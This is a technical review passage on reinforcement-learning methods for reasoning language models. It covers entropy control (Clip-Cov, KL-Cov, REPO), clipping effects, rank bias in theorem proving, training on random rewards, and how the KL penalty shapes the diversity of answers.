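An adaptive entropy bonus changes its coefficient during training instead of keeping it fixed. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the bonus only when entropy was below a target. They raised the coefficient by one increment after each training step with entropy below the target and lowered it by the same amount after each step with entropy above it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and set the target at the model's entropy before training, 0.366.

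With the adaptive bonus, entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around the target. The model kept most of its entropy while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4 percent to 45.4 percent. Ordinary GRPO, with four updates per batch, reached 45.0 percent with an entropy of only 0.02. A method that accelerated the collapse scored 45.5 percent, so low entropy didn't rule out high accuracy. The adaptive bonus had a larger advantage over GRPO when the model was given repeated attempts, with an average pass@64 of 73.8 percent compared with 71.3 percent.

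Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on programming to +0.63 on following instructions. A developer therefore can't infer a model's accuracy from its entropy, though Cui and colleagues' curve may still describe runs without intervention.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens that lower entropy most, instead of trying to maintain entropy across all tokens. They subtracted the batch averages from each sampled token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences to get a score. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65. They based two methods on this score.

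Clip-Cov leaves some high-scoring tokens out of the update:

1. The training program computes the score of every token in the batch.
2. It collects the tokens with scores between two bounds, 1 and 5 in the main experiments.
3. From these it draws a random selection, equal to 0.02 percent of all tokens in the batch.
4. It ignores the selected tokens in this update and trains on the rest as usual.

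KL-Cov keeps them in, but restrains them:

1. The training program computes the same scores and ranks the tokens.
2. It selects the top 0.2 percent for the 7B model, or the top 0.02 percent for the 32B model.
3. It adds a KL penalty to those tokens alone, measured from the policy that sampled the rollouts instead of the reference model.

Over seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 38.6 percent with GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. The 32B model gained more, averaging 45.8 percent with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. Its largest gains were on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, where KL-Cov raised accuracy from 21.8 to 36.8 percent and from 16.2 to 30.8 percent. Once entropy under GRPO had plateaued, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher.

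With bounds of 1 and 5, Clip-Cov mainly spares rare tokens in wrong responses from a penalty. It does little to restrain the reinforcement of common correct answers, although Cui and colleagues motivate their methods by the danger of rewarding tokens that are already likely. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if the batch average is −0.4, even a token with probability 1 is only 0.4 above it. Multiplying that by an advantage of +1.73 gives a score of 0.69, which is below the lower bound. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response is 4.2 below the average, and with an advantage of −0.58 it scores 2.4, which is within the bounds.

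*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports measurements that fit this reading. In a 7B model trained with GRPO, the top 1 percent of tokens accounted for 92 percent of the positive covariance within failed responses, but only 10 percent within successful ones, so extreme scores occur mostly in failed responses.

Yet rewards may contribute more than penalties to the overall collapse in entropy. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, but stayed at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. They also tried ignoring a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages. This crude method nearly matched Clip-Cov's single-attempt accuracy, at 44.9 percent against 45.0, but had a lower pass@64, at 73.1 percent against 75.8.

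Researchers also disagree about how well the covariance predicts changes in entropy. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with measured entropy changes in three models and found almost no correlation, at most 0.05. Their own estimate, which accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, had a correlation of about 0.4. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that the covariance correctly predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints.

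The results are compatible because the two groups tested different things. Yu and colleagues used the actual logit changes, as the theorem requires. Since the theorem is an approximation for small changes, their success mainly confirms that the changes were small enough for it to hold. Hao and colleagues tested a shortcut that replaces the logit changes with advantages. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov use this kind of shortcut to choose their tokens.

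### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues built controllers that respond to entropy during training. Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO) changes a token's advantage from A to A − βL, where L is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that position. In the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, L is +0.45 for the most likely token and −1.50 for the least likely. With A = 1 and β = 0.1, their advantages become 0.96 and 1.15, so the update gives more weight to a rare success than to a common one.

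In the version the researchers tested most, β is proportional to the size of the advantage. A controller records the policy's entropy in the first iteration. It doubles the strength of the correction after each iteration with entropy below that level and halves it after each one with entropy above it. If the correction becomes small enough, the controller reverses its sign, so REPO can also lower entropy. REPO needs only the probabilities of sampled tokens, so it uses less memory than an exact entropy bonus.

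The second method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping threshold by 5 percent at a time to bring entropy back to its starting value. It builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper threshold. Park, Kim and colleagues found in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that clipping rewarded updates lowers entropy, while clipping penalised ones raises it.

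Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks with simulated apps. Training with GRPO reduced the models' entropy by nearly 90 percent. REPO scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO. Runs with more entropy throughout training tended to reach higher accuracy, especially on AppWorld, but entropy differences that appeared only in the last steps made little difference.

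They also trained the 8B model on one task and then on the other. The model trained with GRPO on the first task learned the second poorly, whereas the one trained with REPO still had enough entropy to explore. This is better evidence for the value of entropy than a benchmark score at the end of one run, because it measures whether the model can still learn.

But the best AppWorld result came from RLOO, which has no entropy controller. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. It makes one update per batch and then samples again, so it avoids the repeated updates on the same rollouts that make entropy fall faster. With a more precise number format, it solved 79 percent of the normal test tasks and 71 percent of the harder ones.

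Numerical precision also affects entropy. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes probability ratios look slightly too large and stops the probabilities of rare tokens from growing too early. When Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and changed the number format, entropy in a DAPO run rose instead of collapsing. Rounding may therefore have contributed to some of the collapses in earlier papers.

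### How well entropy control holds up

Later comparisons have not consistently reproduced the gains from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy in percent. The comparisons used different benchmarks, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Study and model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
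| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | 41.2 | not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 24.4 | 27.8 | 23.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |

No later group has replicated the large improvement on the 32B model, because none tested a model of that size. Hao and colleagues obtained better results with their own method, STEER. It gives each token a weight between 0.7 and 1, with the lowest weights for tokens that have the largest predicted effect on entropy. STEER scored 48.6 percent on the Math-7B model and 45.2 percent on the 14B model.

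In November 2026, Yu and colleagues published the most direct test of entropy as a guide to accuracy. They trained the 3B and 7B models with six methods on the same 8,000 problems. The ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy at either size. GTPO, a method designed to limit rises in entropy, drove entropy almost to zero early in training. Its 7B model still solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, against 71.8 for GRPO. Its pass@64 was the lowest reported, at 89.6 percent against 93.0.

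One reason for the mismatch is that wrong responses had higher average token entropy than correct ones in every trained model. The difference remained between responses to the same questions, although for GTPO it was within the margin of error. A method can therefore keep entropy high by preserving uncertainty in responses that are wrong anyway.

These rankings are uncertain because Yu and colleagues ran each method once per model size, and some of the benchmarks are small. KL-Cov's lead over GRPO on the 7B model comes from solving nine more problems across two AIME exams and a third competition. On MATH500, it scored three points lower than GRPO.

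Training with Clip-Cov also failed outright. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent and never recovered. (The paper's results table gives 72.8 percent for step 3,600.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Once nearly every response failed, most groups had no learning signal left, and Clip-Cov could not restore it because it only removes tokens from an update.

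A single run can't show whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown. Verma got better results with it on his search agent, where it held entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750, and accuracy improved. In another of his Clip-Cov runs, however, response length collapsed after a promising start. He recommends monitoring response length and validation accuracy alongside entropy.

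## Which correct answers are reinforced in practice, and what clipping does

To find out which correct answers gained probability during training, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the same answers before and after training. The model's entropy isn't enough to determine this. Researchers first made the comparison for single tokens, in machine translation.

### A precedent in machine translation

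Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, studied the use of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, to improve translation systems. They based the reward on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. They suspected that REINFORCE could help only where a system was already nearly right, because it mostly samples tokens to which the system assigns high probability.

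One simulation modeled the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation system. The best token earned a reward of 2, any other token that started among the ten most likely earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

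In a real translation system, REINFORCE raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. But when Choshen and colleagues gave every translation the same reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from a "peakiness effect", in which already likely tokens gain probability regardless of the reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, agreed that training made the distributions peakier but disagreed that this explained the gains. They adapted a system to a kind of text it had not been trained on, where it had more to learn. BLEU rewards raised its score from 20.35 to 22.62, and to 24.53 when they subtracted the average reward as a baseline. A constant reward brought no notable gain. Some correct tokens also moved up from the lowest ranks, especially when they sampled at a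 higher temperature.

The constant-reward effect can't occur in GRPO, where equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero. The difficulty of lifting low-ranked tokens is more relevant to language models today. But both translation studies treated one token as correct at each position, so they didn't test what happens when several answers are equally good.

### Rank bias in theorem proving

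He and colleagues tested this with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The checker accepts any valid proof, however unusual. They trained a proof-writing model from DeepSeek on 9,600 theorems, going through the set once and sampling 32 proofs per theorem. They then measured what they call the uplift rate:

1. They took the sampled proofs for the first 800 theorems.
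2. For each theorem, they ranked the 32 proofs by their probability under the initial model.
3. They checked whether the final model gave each correct proof a higher probability than the initial model had.
4. For each rank, they calculated the share of correct proofs that had gained.

He et al. found that the likelier a correct proof was before training, the more often training raised its probability. Training almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. They call this pattern rank bias. They used ranks instead of raw probability ratios because the ratios contained extreme outliers.

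Rare sampling can't fully explain rank bias, because every proof in the comparison had appeared among the rollouts. If each proof had its own logit, the update on its group would make a correct proof more likely, unless all 32 proofs in the group were correct and gave no signal. Something else must have prevented or reversed this increase for the rare proofs. One possible cause is the model's training on another 8,800 theorems, which may have favoured the usual style of proof over unusual ones.

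Length could also distort the ranking, since long proofs tend to have low probabilities. But He and colleagues found the same bias in a small test without any text, where a two-layer network chose one of 128 actions, so length can't be the cause there.

### The case against the optimizer

Andre He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes rank bias, because the GRPO objective doesn't favour likely proofs. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so raising one correct proof's probability from 0.001 to 0.0012 improves the objective as much as raising another's from 0.1 to 0.12. An optimizer that could adjust each proof separately and fully maximised the objective would raise the probability of every sampled correct proof by about 20 percent, where clipping removes any further benefit, but default GRPO didn't do this.

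This argument works by ruling out other causes, but it doesn't rule out parameter sharing. He et al. assume that training can adjust each proof's probability independently, but all the proofs' probabilities depend on the same network parameters. They also didn't compare optimizers. Clipping is an unlikely cause of the bias in their default run, because that run took only one gradient step per batch. Every ratio is exactly 1 before the first step, so there is nothing to clip.

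Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward for likely correct proofs:

rᵢ = Rᵢ × (1 − β × (G − rankᵢ)/G).

Rᵢ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, G is the group size, and the most likely proof has rank 0. He et al. set β to 0.25. In a group of 32, a correct proof then gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely, while a wrong proof still gets 0.

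Suppose a group has four proofs, and only the most likely and the least likely are correct. Ordinary GRPO gives both correct proofs an advantage of +1. With the unlikeliness reward, the most likely proof gets +0.77 and the least likely gets +1.21.

He and colleagues use a formula that can lower the probability of a correct proof, although they write that correctness still determines the direction of each update. If only the least likely of 32 proofs is wrong, the mean reward is 0.84, and the twelve most likely proofs earn less than that, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. This may help variety. In the run that combined the unlikeliness reward with two passes over each batch, the number of different proofs fell at first and later recovered, whereas it fell throughout training in the other runs.

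The second remedy is to take more gradient steps on the same batch. He and colleagues reason that the first steps push likely proofs past the clipping limit, so that later steps work mostly on the rare ones, but they didn't report which proofs reached the limit. With two or three passes per batch, the bias remained, but the probability of all proofs, including rare ones, rose more often. A simpler explanation would be that extra steps strengthen every update. Sampling and checking a batch took about 120 seconds, and each pass added about 70 seconds, so a training step with three passes took 74 percent longer than a step with one pass. With four passes, training became unstable.

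The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each model solved in at least one of its 32 attempts. The static model received no updates. The others trained on each theorem only once, so earlier training on the same theorem couldn't have helped them.

| Training method | Passes per batch | KL coefficient | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | none | none | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
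| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best variant solved 358 more theorems than the static model, compared with 153 more for default GRPO. But every variant also had a stronger KL penalty than the default run. He and colleagues trained a control model with only the stronger penalty, and it still failed to make the rarest proofs more likely, but they don't report how many theorems it solved. The unlikeliness reward slightly reduced accuracy when the model had only one or two attempts. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the best variant solved 48.8 percent of a standard benchmark, miniF2F, with 32 attempts, about the same as DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning model at 49.2 percent.

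### How clipping works

Clipping matters when the training program updates the policy several times before sampling again:

1. The program samples rollouts and records the probability of each token.
2. It divides the rollouts into smaller batches and updates the policy after each one.
3. At each update, it computes a ratio for every token in the batch: the current probability divided by the recorded one.
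4. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio is above 1.2, the token contributes nothing to the update. This is upper clipping.
5. If a token has a negative advantage and its ratio is below 0.8, it also contributes nothing. This is lower clipping.

The limits don't fix a token's probability in place. Updates from other tokens can still carry it further in either direction.

The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with two rewarded tokens. A token with a recorded probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it or any other token with a recorded probability above 0.83. In the researchers' own training, the tokens that upper clipping affected had an average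 probability below 0.2.

The lower limit also acts mostly on rare tokens, but it limits how far their probability falls. A penalised token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.008, after its logit has fallen by 0.22. A token at 0.9 reaches its limit at 0.72, after a fall of 1.25, so training can lower a likely token's logit much more before clipping stops it. Lower clipping therefore raises entropy, whereas upper clipping lowers it by keeping rare tokens from rising.

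This complicates He and colleagues' explanation of why extra gradient steps help. For the same change in logit, a rare token reaches the upper clipping limit before a common one does. High-probability proofs can reach it first only if the updates raise their tokens' logits much more.

### Raising the upper limit

Clip-higher, the remedy in *DAPO*, raises the upper limit from 20 to 28 percent. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before clipping stops it. The difference is small for one round of sampling, but it compounds. If the token reached the limit ten rounds in a row, it would end at 0.118 instead of 0.062. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 20 percent because loosening it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

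With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and responses became more varied. The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. As the team added its techniques to GRPO one after another, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 50 percent. Clip-higher accounted for the rise from 36 to 38 percent, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher reduced entropy collapse. An adaptive entropy bonus did too, but it needed careful tuning.

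Park and colleagues separated the effects of the two limits more cleanly. They copied a 3-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state, then applied the same update to each copy with different clipping settings. Upper clipping lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and lower clipping raised it by about 0.0006. These changes come from a single update, and a training run makes hundreds or thousands.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each of three clipping settings and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. With both limits at 20 percent, pass@32 was 53.5 percent and single-attempt accuracy was 38.0 percent. Without upper clipping, the scores were 58.5 and 38.2 percent, and without lower clipping they were 50.2 and 35.6 percent. Results varied by several points between runs, so the evidence that lower clipping helps is weak. Entropy fell even without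 upper clipping, because the true rewards also lowered it.

The direction of these effects depends on the shape of the model's distribution. Park and colleagues prove the direction for positions where one token has most of the probability, and such positions are common. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and at 92 percent after 360 steps. In a network with random weights, whose distribution is almost flat, entropy barely changed whichever limit they removed.

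### Training on random rewards

Rewarding responses by coin flip is a stricter test of clipping. The reward is unrelated to the response, so without clipping, the updates that raise a response's probability and those that lower it cancel out on average. Clipping removes some of these updates and not others, which can leave a consistent bias.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. (The lead author is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.) Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. They argue that clipping caused the gain by amplifying habits from pretraining. Before training, the model wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for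 answers without code. After training on random rewards, the model wrote code in more than 90 percent of its answers.

The increase in code can explain only about half of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points. The model must therefore also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, several kinds of flawed rewards changed the Qwen model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

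Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping causes the gain in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the random-reward training on the same Qwen model several times with and several times without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the calculation compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from update to update and averages out, while a small bias in a constant direction can build up over many updates.

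Chen and colleagues find that entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. They attribute the rise to noise. For a choice between two options, they prove that random updates without clipping tend to raise entropy if one option has a probability above 0.824, and to lower it otherwise. Measurements by Park and colleagues suggest that language models usually give one option a probability above that level.

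Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose, so falling entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. This is evidence against Park and colleagues, who suggest that random rewards work mainly by lowering entropy. Random rewards also lowered entropy in all the model families they tested (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), but Shao and colleagues saw clear gains only in Qwen.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their responses are correct, so the rewards do less damage. But in their formula, the average damage equals the advantage that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards, so correct responses have an average advantage of zero no matter how strong the model is. The formula may explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

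The source of the gains is therefore still unclear. These experiments track entropy and accuracy rather than individual answers, so they don't show which of several correct answers clipping favours. They do show that clipping can narrow a pretrained model's distribution even when the reward doesn't favour any answer.

Removing clipping is risky. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using random rewards and no clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

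## What the KL penalty preserves and what it does not

Clipping limits how far a policy moves between one round of sampling and the next, whereas the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model for the whole run. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the model's language from drifting, stop the model from over-optimising the reward, and limit forgetting. Developers didn't adopt it mainly to preserve variety.

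The KL penalty doesn't guarantee diverse samples, though many researchers expected it to protect diversity. They reasoned that a pretrained model can give many different answers, so a policy that stays close to it should keep them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this formally: if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy under the penalty does too, and therefore can't collapse onto a few answers. But that probability can be far too small for an answer ever to appear in a sample.

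The same paper splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The first part is an ordinary entropy bonus. The second favours answers that the reference model already finds likely.

### The best policy under the penalty

Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and E is the average over the policy's answers. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

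J(π) = −β × E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, C, turns it into one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / C.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objective then becomes J(π) = β log C − β × KL(π‖π\*). C doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

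Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer probability 0.30, a rare correct answer 0.03, and wrong answers the remaining 0.67. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policies are:

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
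| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from the ratio between any two answers under the best policy:

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. In every row of the table, the common correct answer is ten times as likely as the rare one. Changing β moves probability between correct and wrong answers but does not change this ratio.

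When β is small, even a slight difference in reward produces a very large ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it becomes 12 times as likely. At β = 0.001, the worse answer still has a probability above zero, as formally guaranteed, but the model will never produce it in practice.

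When an answer has a higher reward but a lower reference probability than another, β determines which one the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 tokens with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives the two equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. In the simulation, the policy favoured the region with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10. A developer who wanted the policy to produce both would need a β within a narrow range, and that range differs between pairs of answers.

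GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correctly optimising this objective reduces diversity. That is right for graded rewards with a small β, but too strong for pass-or-fail rewards. In the table, the rare correct answer triples in probability at β = 0.1, and the best policy leaves the ratio between the rare and common correct answers unchanged from pretraining.

### Why forward KL is not a cure

The penalty above is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). Forward KL swaps the two distributions, giving KL(π_ref‖π). Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", because forward KL heavily penalises a policy that gives very little probability to any output the reference model produces. This suggests that switching to forward KL would be an easy fix.

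GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. The curve has to either pick one peak or stretch over both. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks under either divergence, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

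where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio.

When rewards are unequal, forward KL concentrates probability much less than reverse KL does. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 at β = 0.001, the better answer ends up 200 times as likely as the other under forward KL, compared with e^100 times under reverse KL. The worse answer keeps a probability of 0.5 percent, so a large number of samples would find it. The direction of the penalty therefore matters, though in this case both directions put more than 99 percent of the probability on one answer.

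Many GRPO runs may already use something close to forward KL by accident. Programs can't compute the divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from the rollouts. GRPO's usual estimator gives the right value for reverse KL on average, but Shah and colleagues show that adding it to the loss, as GRPO does, gives the wrong gradient, one that matches forward KL token by token. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with several versions of the penalty. The version with the correct gradient, which subtracts from the reward the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, gave better results both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

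Researchers disagree about whether deliberately switching from reverse KL to another divergence is worthwhile. *The Choice of Divergence* attributes falling success over repeated attempts to the field's reliance on reverse KL, and proposes other divergences. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the KL direction unchanged and reshapes the reference distribution to bring out reasoning approaches that the reference model rarely uses.

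### Changing the reward to level the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. The training program samples and scores a batch as usual.
2. Among the responses with a reward of at least τ, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor.
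3. It gives every response above the threshold the anchor's reward plus β × (log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(response)).
4. It leaves all other rewards as they are and updates the policy.

With reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03 and β = 0.1, MARA leaves the common correct answer's reward at 1 and raises the rare one's to 1 + 0.1 × log 10 = 1.23. The best policy then gives each answer a probability of almost exactly one half. Under a reverse KL penalty, the reference probabilities of the good answers cancel out of the update, so MARA acts as an entropy bonus among good answers only and doesn't encourage nonsense.

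In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and followed the format just as well.

The ordinary runs are also evidence against GX-Chen and colleagues' own explanation. The best policy under the penalty would have kept the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s. Unless that mixture was already almost all one number, the objective can't explain a complete collapse, but the feedback loop between sampling and reinforcement can.

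On open-ended requests, scored by a reward model, the gains were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and counted how many of ten responses to a prompt were meaningfully different. The untrained model averaged 4.01 and ordinary training 3.88. MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 suggests a real improvement. A measure of how far apart the responses were in meaning hardly changed. Scores from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one.

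In two molecule-design tasks, MARA found about 4 percent more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method. With a different setting of the training algorithm, it found slightly fewer on one of the tasks.

None of these tests involved long mathematical solutions. For those, MARA's bonus could reward unusual wording as well as unusual methods, as UCPO's weights could, and it could become very large. If two correct 1,000-token solutions differ in log-probability by an average of 0.1 per token, they differ by 100 in total. At β = 0.04, the less likely solution would receive a bonus of 4, four times the reward for being correct.

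### Minority preferences in RLHF

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty prevents a model from faithfully reflecting how people split over which answer is better, even if the reward model has captured their preferences perfectly.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the odds that people prefer one answer to another are e raised to the difference in reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer coffee and 40 percent prefer tea. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies these odds by the reference model's odds. If the reference model suggests tea only 5 percent of the time, the trained policy suggests it 3.4 percent of the time. If the reference model suggests both equally often, the trained policy suggests tea 40 percent of the time, matching people's preferences. But at β = 0.1,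 even with this balanced reference model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 grow to 1.5^10, or 58 to 1, and tea falls to 1.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, preference collapse. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that would remove it. They prove that the penalty must be −log π(y), added to the reward with a weight of exactly 1, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is an entropy bonus. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), which reproduces the 60–40 split. They want this only for questions of opinion or taste, since a model shouldn't give a wrong sum 40 percent of the time.

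In practice, this preference-matching term produced unreadable text. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible sentences, and without a reference model, only the reward discourages the policy from producing them. For Meta's older OPT-1.3B model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

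One test of this version measured the divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and those of the reward model. At β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The closer match did not make the Llama model's output more varied. Its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while its responses more than doubled in length.

This measure can mislead because it compares the probabilities of two particular texts, and the longer one is usually far less probable, whatever opinion it expresses. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama's reference probabilities for such pairs were mostly near 0 or 1, and they suspect that length is the reason. A model could look completely one-sided by this measure and still voice both opinions in many different wordings.

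### What happens as β rises

If all correct answers earn the same reward, the formula predicts that β affects only accuracy, not the diversity of correct answers. At β = 0.3, the best policy has e^(1/0.3), or about 28, times the reference model's odds of being correct, so a model that starts at 1 percent can reach at most 22 percent, while one that starts at 50 percent can reach 97 percent. At β = 0.04, the factor is about 70 billion, so the limit hardly matters.

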